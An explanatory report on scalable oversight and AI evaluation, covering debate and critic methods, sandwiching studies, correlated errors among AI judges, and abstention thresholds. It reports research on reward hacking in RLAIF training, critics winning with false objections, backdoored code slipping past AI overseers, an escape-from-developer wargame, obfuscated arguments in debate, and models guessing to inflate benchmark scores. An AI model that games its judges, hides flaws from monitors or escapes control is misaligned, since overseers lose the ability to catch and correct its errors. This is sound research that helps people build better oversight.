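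Models do much better on some other sets of open conjectures. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses 492 formalised conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. With $200 to spend on each conjecture, the two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved 43% to 44% of a random subset, which would come to about 216 of the full set. An earlier run at $50 each had resolved 147. Success rose with spending, with no clear sign of levelling off, though each further gain cost more than the last. The two newest models were only a few percentage points ahead of the previous generation.

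Extra attempts create less work for people when a program checks them. If a model writes 100 informal proofs and two are valid, someone may have to read all 100. If it writes them in Lean, the program rejects the 98 invalid proofs and a person can study the other two. That person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. This is especially important here because an AI system translated these conjectures.

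### Code and professional work

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Programs have tests, but a change can pass them and still not be good enough to use. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, therefore grades work by whether a project's maintainer, who looks after the project and decides which changes go in, would merge it. Its 132 tasks come from real open-source projects.

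This standard is stricter because the maintainer has to work with the code later. A change can produce the right outputs and still be so tangled that the next person to edit it will break something. During training, the programs Wen and colleagues' model wrote became better at passing simple tests but harder to read. A benchmark that counts only passed tests would have shown only the improvement.

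Models have improved on tasks that tests can grade. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 complex tasks done by typing commands into a computer, Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 59%, compared with 40% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain is smaller on GDP.pdf, where models reason about long professional documents and are graded against a detailed list of criteria. Astra met every criterion on 31% of its attempts, and Sol on 27%. More than two thirds of Astra's attempts had at least one fault, which a client would have to find without the list of criteria.

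A list of criteria can also miss faults. Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of legal work with Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The current version compares every document a model writes with the source documents for the task. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets all the criteria. Without that rule, a memo could cover every required point, rely on something the sources don't contain, and still get full marks. A busy partner at a law firm who checks only for the required points could miss the same error.

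None of these benchmarks records how many faults an ordinary reviewer would accept, so they can't show whether errors in long work have become harder to catch. One of them, AA-Briefcase, does offer a hint. It tests models on business projects that would take several weeks and involve thousands of files, and it rates analysis separately from presentation. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the analysis improved and the presentation got worse. If newer models were mainly getting better at looking right, presentation should have improved faster than analysis.

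Artificial Analysis found a similar split between two Anthropic models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 are effectively tied overall, but Fable 5.1 scores higher on analysis (2,025 points to 1,980) and lower on presentation (1,495 to 1,572). This is some evidence against the idea that newer models only gain in polish. But in both pairs, the model with the weaker analysis produced the better-looking work, which is a concern for anyone who uses polish to decide how carefully to check.

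## Can AI assistance keep human checking reliable as models improve?

People can use one AI system to help check the work of another. If this makes errors easier to catch, human oversight could keep working on tasks that an unaided person can't judge. But the assisting systems have to improve along with the models being checked, and they make mistakes too.

Suppose a city council asks a model whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The model writes a 200-page report concluding that the new buses would pay for themselves in 8 years. The report has one mistake, on page 140, where it uses the electricity price from 2019. At the current price, the buses would take 15 years to pay for themselves. The official who has to approve the report has one afternoon to check it and isn't an expert on transport.

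### How AI help could find the mistake

Task decomposition replaces one large judgement with many small ones. A model first splits the conclusion into the claims it depends on, such as those about the buses' purchase price, energy costs and maintenance costs. It then splits the energy costs into the distance driven, the electricity used per kilometre and the price of electricity. A person can check that price against the current tariff in a minute, without knowing anything about buses. OpenAI trained a model to summarise books in a similar way. People judged its summaries of long passages with the help of its summaries of shorter ones.

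The number of claims grows quickly. If each claim is split into ten parts, one claim becomes 1,000 after three rounds. AI systems can check most of them, but then someone has to know how far to trust those systems. Some mistakes also don't belong to any one part. Every figure in the bus report could be right even if the report omits the chargers the city has to buy.

A critique model, or critic, instead reads the whole report and lists the faults it finds. If one listed fault is that the price on page 140 comes from an old tariff, the official can look up the new tariff. The official no longer has to search for mistakes, but still has to judge whether the listed faults are real. In the study of Nature-family reviews, about one in five of the points that only AI reviewers raised were incorrect. An empty list is also hard to interpret, because the critic may have missed a mistake.

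In debate, a second model attacks the report while the first defends it, and the official acts as judge. The attacking model claims that the report's estimate of energy costs is too low. The defending model answers that a city contract fixes the price at the 2019 level. The attacking model then produces the contract, and the official only has to read the date to see that it expired last year. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exchange about a large code change, which ends with the judge checking which version of a software library is in use.

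Developers can also use the judge's verdicts as rewards in training. One model gains what the other loses, so the attacking model should learn to find real faults and the defending model to give answers without them. This works only if true objections convince the judge more easily than false ones.

### What debate can do in theory

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle much harder problems by watching a debate than by working alone. Suppose a model's answer is that no route through 50 cities is shorter than 3,000 kilometres. The model has no short evidence for this, but if the answer is wrong, an opponent can refute it by producing a shorter route. If the opponent is certain to find such a route whenever one exists, its failure to produce one proves the answer correct.

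In complexity theory, a judge who can only do quick checks of evidence can settle problems in NP. A longer debate between two perfect debaters lets the same judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they never overlook a flaw. Real models can recognise that an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this obstacle, the obfuscated arguments problem, with prime numbers. A quick test can show that the product of two very large primes isn't itself prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A debater that claims the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim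 that each range contains no actual factor. Its opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, and loses if it challenges a true one.

The debater doesn't have to intend this. Such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments. In the bus example, other cities' bills might show the attacking model that the energy costs are too low, but not which of 1,000 figures is responsible.

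In prover-estimator debate, the prover splits its claim into smaller ones. Its opponent, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and instead gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach something a person can judge. The prover earns a reward only if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error, and a larger error earns more.

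Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of them false, and neither model can identify the false one. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true claim, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little from a flaw that neither model can find.

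This protection also causes some correct arguments to be rejected. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing when each supporting claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of 100 claims to be true, one error overturns it, so ρ is 100.

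The bus report is fragile in this way because one wrong price changes its conclusion. Prover-estimator debate might reject even a corrected version unless the author model added independent support, such as energy bills from cities that already run electric buses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust conclusions that depend very precisely on many uncertain claims. That makes sense for fuzzy questions, but a mathematical proof can be valid even though it depends on every step.

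*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of debate that uses random checks. The opponent wins if it shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, it picks a supporting claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose an author model's argument is that two thirds of the papers on a topic support its claim, but fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the papers it cites as support must then not support the claim, so a single random pick finds one of these at least 25% of the time. If the argument is instead that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single wrongly cited paper could overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50.

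Random checks save a great deal of work when an argument has several levels. With three levels, 99 claims at each split and ρ equal to 4, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If the original conclusion is false, following random picks down to the bottom has at least a 1 in 64 chance of finding a false claim. About 290 tries would give a 99% chance of finding one, and a person would judge only one small claim per try. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it uses a person's judgement only through questions and answers.

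Similarly, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that a judge needs to inspect very little of an efficient debate's transcript. But a few judgements are enough only if they are correct, and these theorems assume they are. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops this assumption. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person does the check incorrectly. Someone would have to measure both rates for each kind of work.

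Experts can miss errors in these arguments too. The main theorem in the first version of the prover-estimator paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of its authors found the error and published a corrected version in July 2026.

### Testing help on people who know less than the model

To test an oversight method, researchers need to know which answers are right, but the method is meant for tasks on which overseers can't tell. Sandwiching solves this problem. Researchers choose a model that knows more than the overseers but less than experts. The overseers use the method without consulting the experts, and the researchers then compare the overseers' judgements with the experts' answers. In the bus example, the researchers would first learn about page 140 from a transport economist, then let the official use a critic or a debate.

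The first test was Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Samuel Bowman and colleagues. Participants answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and questions about long texts they didn't have time to read in full. They could chat with a model they knew to be unreliable. With this simple help, they did substantially better than either the model alone or people without help.

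This doesn't necessarily mean they could tell when the model was wrong. Suppose the model gets 65% of 100 questions right, and a participant knows the answers to 20 of them. If the participant answers those 20 and copies the model on the other 80, the expected score is 20 + 0.65 × 80 = 72, as long as the model is equally accurate on both groups. The pair beats the model even though the participant caught no errors on the unfamiliar questions. The gain disappears once the model also knows everything the participant knows.

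Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found signs of this strategy when they reanalysed the original data in *Confirmation bias*. On the academic and professional questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. If the gains had come mainly from cross-examining the model, longer conversations should have helped, although participants may also have had longer conversations about harder questions.

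Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with questions on subjects that participants were unlikely to know much about. They gave 192 people four questions each, one apiece on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. The participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that its initial answer was right on three of the four.

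Participants got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by copying its initial answers. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model initially got wrong, but their overall score implies that they missed about 100 that it got right. An overseer who distrusts a mostly reliable model can easily reject more correct answers than wrong ones.

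In 20 of the 72 successes, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so the success didn't come from good questioning. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions or worked out the answer from what the model told them, which is closer to what scalable oversight needs.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them less inclined to follow its initial answer, and more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a second study, participants searched the internet to check the model's long answers, and half also received the model's guidance on how to check them. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

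Sandwiching works only while experts know more than the model. A method that helps non-experts oversee today's models may not help experts oversee models that know more than they do. Sandwiching experiments can at least rule out methods that fail on the easier problem.

### Help from critics

An overseer may follow a critic's verdict without checking it, so what the critic shows matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people who checked facts in AI answers. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its explanation, its confidence and its label for the answer. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. For the bus report, this suggests that a critic should show the official the current tariff next to page 140 rather than only state that the price is wrong.

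People don't have to check everything. Jain and colleagues also combined AI and human ratings based on the AI rater's confidence. The combination was more accurate than either alone, which suggests that people and AI raters made partly different mistakes.

Critics can also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. (RLAIF is like RLHF, except that an AI system gives the ratings.) The judge saw only the model's solution in one version of the training, and also saw a critique in the other. The same model wrote the solutions and the critiques, with different prompts. The judge voted eight times, and if 6 of the 8 votes favoured the solution, the solution received a reward of 0.75 and the critique 0.25.

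The researchers knew the correct answers but didn't use them for training in either version. Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the judge became worse at recognising correct answers, and the model's accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's highest accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for matching the answer key. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with known answers.

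The gain in peak accuracy is only 2 points, but the stability matters more. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training. When the researchers weakened the judge, training without a critic failed sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for the weaker judge.

Word limits were essential to this result. Without them, the critic soon won on almost every problem, so the judge's verdicts no longer depended on the quality of the solution. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. In a similar experiment by Wells and co-workers, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the critic learned to convince the judge with false objections, although the solutions still became more accurate.

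It isn't clear how far the result would extend to work such as the bus report. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound, and no people took part. In another 2026 study, Elasky and co-workers found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This leaves some room for optimism, because critics built from developers' newest models should improve as the models do.

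### Debates before people and models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on debate and describes the evidence as mixed. In early experiments, short debates didn't make judges more accurate. Later experiments had better results when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat asking judges to answer directly.

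Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In many experiments, the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it is right only 50% of the time. A real model may be right far more often, so debate can look better in these experiments than it would in practice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this by not forcing the consultant to defend false answers, and Recchia and colleagues used the model's own answers for a similar reason.

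Carro and colleagues tested debate on people with mistaken beliefs. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about their topic. Each judge chose between two narrower statements about the topic, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The study included 507 human judgements across five experiments.

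| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The gains from debate and from weighted voting were statistically significant. The change on related questions wasn't, although the paper describes it as a benefit that carried over. The debates clearly corrected some false beliefs, but over 40% of the judges still chose the false statement after reading the debate. With roughly a hundred judgements per experiment, their accuracy of 57.6% is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing.

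Debate didn't reliably help weaker AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall wasn't quite statistically significant. This matters because people can't judge every debate during training, so developers would want AI judges for most of them.

Cooperation between models may help weaker judges more than competition does. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked together to resolve their disagreement, and weaker AI judges that read the result did better than with debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. If the models are honest but sometimes wrong, cooperation may reveal why they disagree. It offers less protection if both have learned to say whatever the judge will approve.

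### Does the help last as the gap grows?

A method that works with today's models may fail when the model is much more capable than the overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games between an AI overseer and an AI opponent that tries to defeat oversight. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess, to predict how often the overseer wins:

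*p* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>),

where *E*<sub>G</sub> is the overseer's rating in the game and *E*<sub>H</sub> is the opponent's. If the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. If its rating is 200 points lower, it wins about 24% of the time, and if it is 400 points lower, about 9%.

General ability doesn't translate equally into skill at every game, so the researchers compared each model's game ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena. They expected a very weak model to gain nothing from small improvements because it can't play at all. Above some level of general ability, they expected its game rating to rise steadily, then level off once it plays about as well as possible.

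In the debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In a game about hidden flaws in code, greater ability helped the opponent more than the overseer, mainly because more capable opponents were better at writing flawed programs that still worked. Once a program worked, they were no more likely than weaker opponents to get it past the overseer.

In nested oversight, a weak overseer supervises a slightly stronger model, which then supervises an even stronger one, and so on up to a much stronger model. The gap in ability is smaller at each step than it would be with direct supervision, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps succeeds 90% of the time, all four succeed only 66% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game and estimated the overall success rate when the final model's general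 rating is 400 points above the first overseer's. Under the Elo formula, a gap that size means Chatbot Arena users would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

| Game | Estimated success rate at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify a secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, in which an overseer looks for hidden flaws in programs | 10.0% |
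| Wargames, a simulation in which an AI system tries to escape from its developer | 9.4% |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that debate has by far the highest success rate. But a debate judge who guesses is right half the time, while a random player in the other games almost never wins. Debate's 51.7% is therefore barely better than guessing and isn't good evidence that debate is the safest method. Success rates generally fell as the gap grew.

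Games can show whether overseers or their opponents gain more from greater ability, because games have clear winners and researchers can repeat them thousands of times. But the researchers measured only single games. They calculated the rates for nested oversight by extending the trends from those games and assuming that the steps were independent.

The games are also simpler than real work. The hidden flaws were often obvious to people, and a model that writes about escaping in a simulation may not be able to actually escape. The debates assumed that the two debaters wouldn't cooperate against the judge. The opponents were following instructions to defeat oversight, but a model that makes an honest mistake isn't trying to hide it, so these rates don't measure how often an overseer would miss the old electricity price in the bus report.

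### When the overseer makes the same mistake

A second model can help only if it doesn't share the first model's mistakes. The model that wrote the bus report may have learned the 2019 price from a figure that many websites copied. A critic trained on the same websites may fail to flag the price. In a debate between two copies of the same model, both may accept it. People can share such mistakes too, since models learn some of them from human writing and ratings.

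Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so a measure of shared mistakes has to allow for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an earlier measure, error consistency:

κ = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>).

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree in this sense on 82% of questions by chance (81% both right, 1% both wrong). If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. A κ of 0 means the mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they always coincide.

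Shared mistakes greatly reduce the value of a second opinion. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, and a checker accepts an answer only if it would have given the same one. If the model and the checker both have an error rate of *e*, the checker's false positive rate is

*f* = *e* + κ(1 − *e*).

| Error rate of each | κ | False positive rate | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10% | 1.0% |
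| 10% | 0.5 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 0.8 | 81% | 4.1% |

Both systems are more accurate in the last row than in the row above, and fewer errors get through. But the checker catches only 19% of the model's errors, down from 45%. Most of the improvement comes from the model making fewer mistakes.

Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probabilities that models assign to each answer. They then had nine AI judges mark, without an answer key, other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, partly because more accurate models also got higher marks. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

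In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be right, compared with 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order.

The researchers also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group that came from different developers. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The comparison used multiple-choice questions and doesn't establish why the mistakes became more similar, so the trend may not hold for long reports or newer models.

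Shared mistakes also limit what a developer gains from adding more judges or combining several safety checks. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, when groups of similar judges discussed a question, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself. More diverse groups showed the opposite pattern. Using models from several developers may therefore help, but the results of Goel and colleagues suggest this becomes less effective as models improve. A check against an outside source doesn't depend on the models making different mistakes. Any critic that compares page 140 with the current tariff can find the old price, even if it was trained on the same websites as the report's author.

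## When should a system decline to answer?

A system needs some rule for how sure to be before it answers. Declining to answer can keep it from misleading people with wrong answers, but a system that declines too often is less useful because it also withholds right ones.

### The correctness threshold

In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out a rule for when a machine that classifies patterns, such as printed characters, should reject an item instead of classifying it. The machine should reject the item when the probability of its most likely reading falls below a cut-off, which depends on how serious errors and rejections are.

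To apply this to questions, suppose a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*L*. If the system's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than 0, which means that *p*(1 + *L*) must be greater than *L*. The system should therefore answer only if

*p* > *t*, where *t* = *L* / (1 + *L*).

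This *t* is the correctness threshold. The penalty *L* is the number of correct answers needed to make up for one wrong one.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Expected score of an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Suppose a model at a pub quiz is 60% sure which year a film came out. If a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good, the penalty *L* is 1 and the model should answer, since it needs to be only 50% sure. If a nurse asks for a child's dose of a drug and the model is 60% sure, it should abstain, since even a penalty of 9 requires 90% confidence. For a drug that can kill at the wrong dose, 9 is probably far too low, and a penalty of 999 would require 99.9%.

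The score of 0 for abstaining is also a choice. If abstaining is worth *A*, the threshold becomes (*L* + *A*) / (1 + *L*). When the nurse can easily ask a pharmacist, declining has some value because it prompts the nurse to ask. With *L* at 9 and *A* at 0.5, the threshold rises from 90% to 95%. In an emergency with nobody else to ask, declining does harm, and an *A* of −0.5 lowers the threshold to 85%.

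*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) assumes that supporting a false scientific claim does more harm than rejecting a true one, because it can mean endorsing a treatment that doesn't work. Suppose a system loses 9 points for supporting a false claim and 1 point for rejecting a true one. It should then support a claim that is more than 90% likely to be true, reject one that is less than 50% likely, and abstain in between.

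The threshold should also depend on how likely the overseer is to notice an error. Suppose an error loses 1 point if the overseer catches it and 19 if it goes undetected. If the overseer misses 20% of errors, the average penalty is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 19 = 4.6 points, which gives a threshold of 82%. If the overseer misses 80%, the average penalty is 15.4 points and the threshold is 94%. A model whose errors become harder to catch should therefore abstain more often, even if it makes no more errors than before. When a program checks every answer, the model can abstain less often. A failed Lean proof wastes little more than computing time, so it can make sense for a model to attempt conjectures that it probably can't prove.

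### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most benchmarks report accuracy, which amounts to setting *L* to 0. The threshold is then also 0, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 attempts. That is too rare for anyone to rely on the answer, but guessing still earns more points on average than abstaining.

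Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams because a blank answer scores nothing. They imagine a model that signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, and a similar model that always guesses when unsure. The guessing model gets higher accuracy, so a developer who chooses models by their benchmark results will choose it.

Kalai and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The results show how little we can learn from a model's accuracy. The last three rows of the table can be derived from the others.

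| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Share of its answers that are right | 24% | 46% |
| Score per 100 questions, *L* = 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score per 100 questions, *L* = 3 | −201 | −56 |

The older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy but makes almost three times as many errors. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 51 more than the newer model, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. The newer model scores higher once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.04 points. Because these are different models, abstention may not explain the whole difference between them. Neither is reliable on these questions, and if the penalty were 1 point, a model that declined every question would beat both.

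Some standardised tests for people have long discouraged guessing by deducting points for wrong answers or giving partial credit for blanks. Kalai and colleagues want the main AI benchmarks to do something similar. They think adding a few specialised hallucination tests would achieve little, because hundreds of other tests would still reward guessing.

One objection to penalizing wrong answers is that a benchmark may be meant to measure what a model knows, and a penalized score also reflects how cautious it is. A model with a low score might know very little, or it might know a lot but guess too often. Publishing the numbers of right, wrong and withheld answers would largely solve this, since readers could then apply whatever penalty they choose.

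Accuracy scores make a model that often abstains look worse than it is, but developers can resist the incentive to build models that guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions and had lower accuracy than o4-mini.

### Stating the penalty in the question

If a test deducts 3 points for an error but the instructions don't mention the penalty, a model may be acting sensibly when it gives an answer with 60% confidence. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring in the instructions. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3, the model should answer only if its confidence is above 75%. Testers can ask the same question with different penalties, and a model that follows the rubric will answer less often as the penalty rises.

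*Reproducing the experiments*, the notes that accompany the code for a paper published in *Nature*, describes a test of four frontier models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under different instructions about abstaining. All four models scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9.

A model that scores below zero would have done better by declining every question. The share of its answers that were right fell below the threshold, which is 75% at a penalty of 3 and 90% at a penalty of 9. A model that knew its chances of being right and followed Chow's rule would clear the threshold on average, because it would answer only when those chances were high enough. These models answered too often, either because they overestimated their chances or because they didn't act on the stated penalty, but the score alone doesn't show which.

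The researchers also tried a consistency check, which lowered the models' plain accuracy but raised their scores once the instructions stated a penalty. In general, such checks compare several answers from the same model and treat disagreement between them as a sign of doubt. An invented example shows how a check can have both effects. A model answers 100 questions and gets half of them right, then a check withholds 10 of the right answers and 35 of the wrong ones:

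| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, *L* = 0 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | −100 | −400 |
| With the check | 40 | 15 | 45 | 40 | 25 | −5 | −95 |

The check improves the score whenever the penalty for an error is more than 10/35, or about 0.29 points. A developer who looks only at accuracy would see it fall by 10 points and might leave the check out. In this example, the model still scores below zero at the higher penalties because the check misses 15 errors. A consistency check is least useful against mistakes the model makes every time.

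### The case for abstaining

Abstention makes the remaining answers more trustworthy. On SimpleQA, an answer from GPT-5-thinking-mini has a 46% chance of being right, compared with 24% for one from o4-mini. The two models get about the same number of questions right, but o4-mini gives many more wrong answers, and the user has to work out which ones they are.

Declining to answer matters most where people act on answers they can't easily check. Abdaljalil and colleagues built a system that splits a scientific claim into the conditions it depends on, then uses a separate model to compare each condition with the evidence. The system rejects the claim if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, and supports it only if the evidence supports all of them. It can withhold its verdict when its confidence is below a chosen level.

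One study tested six language models on two sets of scientific claims and biomedical questions. Accuracy differed only modestly between the models, but withholding low-confidence verdicts substantially reduced the error rate among the rest, while the system still answered a moderate share of the questions. In this setting, deciding when to abstain could matter more than the choice of model. However, the confidence measure uses only the critical condition with the clearest evidence, so a verdict can get high confidence even if the evidence on the other conditions is thin.

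Abstention can also direct a reviewer to the questions a model is most likely to get wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 20. Checking at random would find 4 errors on average and leave 16. Now suppose the model abstains on the 20 questions it is least sure about, where it would have made 12 of its errors. If the reviewer settles those 20 questions instead, only 8 errors remain.

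This advantage depends on the model having low confidence on the questions it gets wrong. A model that has learned a popular misconception may output it with high confidence, so a reviewer who checks only the abstentions will miss it.

### The case against

The main drawback of abstention is that it withholds right answers. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. With a threshold of 90%, it declines them all, which prevents about 20 errors but withholds about 80 right answers. Suppose also that a right answer earns 1 point and declining scores 0. If an error loses 9 points, the model should decline, because answering would score −100 on average. If an error loses only 1 point, answering would score +60 on average, so the model should answer. A threshold chosen for questions about drug doses, where errors are serious, would therefore make a model nearly useless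 for trivia.

Raising the penalty may also make models too cautious. A model that declined every question would have outscored all four frontier models in the open-rubric experiment at penalties of 3 and 9, but it would be useless. A high score under a penalty therefore means little without a count of the right answers. Overseers should also check which kinds of questions a model declines, since it could improve its score by avoiding whole subjects.

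Users may still prefer a confident answer. Raters under time pressure tend to approve assertive answers, and a company whose assistant often says "I don't know" could lose customers to one whose assistant always answers. This is a serious commercial objection to abstaining, but it doesn't show that guessing serves customers better. They prefer the assistant that always answers partly because they notice every abstention but miss some of the errors.

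Deciding when to abstain can also be expensive. A check that asks the same question five times needs about five times as much computing. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) at the e-commerce company Shopify tested AI judges that decide whether an assistant can handle a request and, if not, why. The best single judge agreed with human annotators 90.4% of the time. Requiring a consensus of four judges raised agreement to 93.1% but cost about 20 times as much. Shopify used such judges to prepare training examples, so it didn't have to pay for them each time a customer asked a question.

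Kalai and colleagues point out that a model doesn't always need to be large or expensive to identify questions it can't answer. A small model trained on no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model trained on a little has to estimate whether its answer is likely to be right. They argue that being calibrated takes much less computing than being accurate. Repeated checks are only one way to decide when to abstain, and a model that could gauge its uncertainty in a single attempt would avoid most of the heavy computing they require.

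The hardest objection to answer is that people disagree on *L*, the penalty for a wrong answer. The right penalty depends on who is asking, what they will do with the answer and whether they can check it, and a chatbot often knows none of this. "How much paracetamol can a child take?" could come from a parent about to give a dose or from a student writing an essay.

The penalty for errors can also determine which model scores higher. Suppose a bold model gets 68 of every 100 questions right and 22 wrong, while a cautious one gets 59 right and 5 wrong. The bold model scores higher if the penalty is less than about half a point per error, and the cautious one scores higher if it is more. Open rubrics allow testers to report scores at several penalties, though they don't establish which penalty is right. Users with different needs can then choose different models, or set different thresholds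 for the same model.

### Between answering and declining

Chow's rule allows only answering or abstaining, but a system often has other options, such as giving a less precise answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast a birthday given as "September 30" with "sometime in autumn". Suppose a model is 90% sure that a birthday is in autumn but considers all 91 autumn dates equally likely. Any one date then has about a 1% chance of being right, so if a right date earns 1 point and a wrong date loses 1, naming a date has an expected score of about −0.98. If the right season earns 0.3 points and a wrong season loses 1, "sometime in autumn" has an expected score of 0.27 − 0.10 = 0.17, which is better than naming a date or abstaining.

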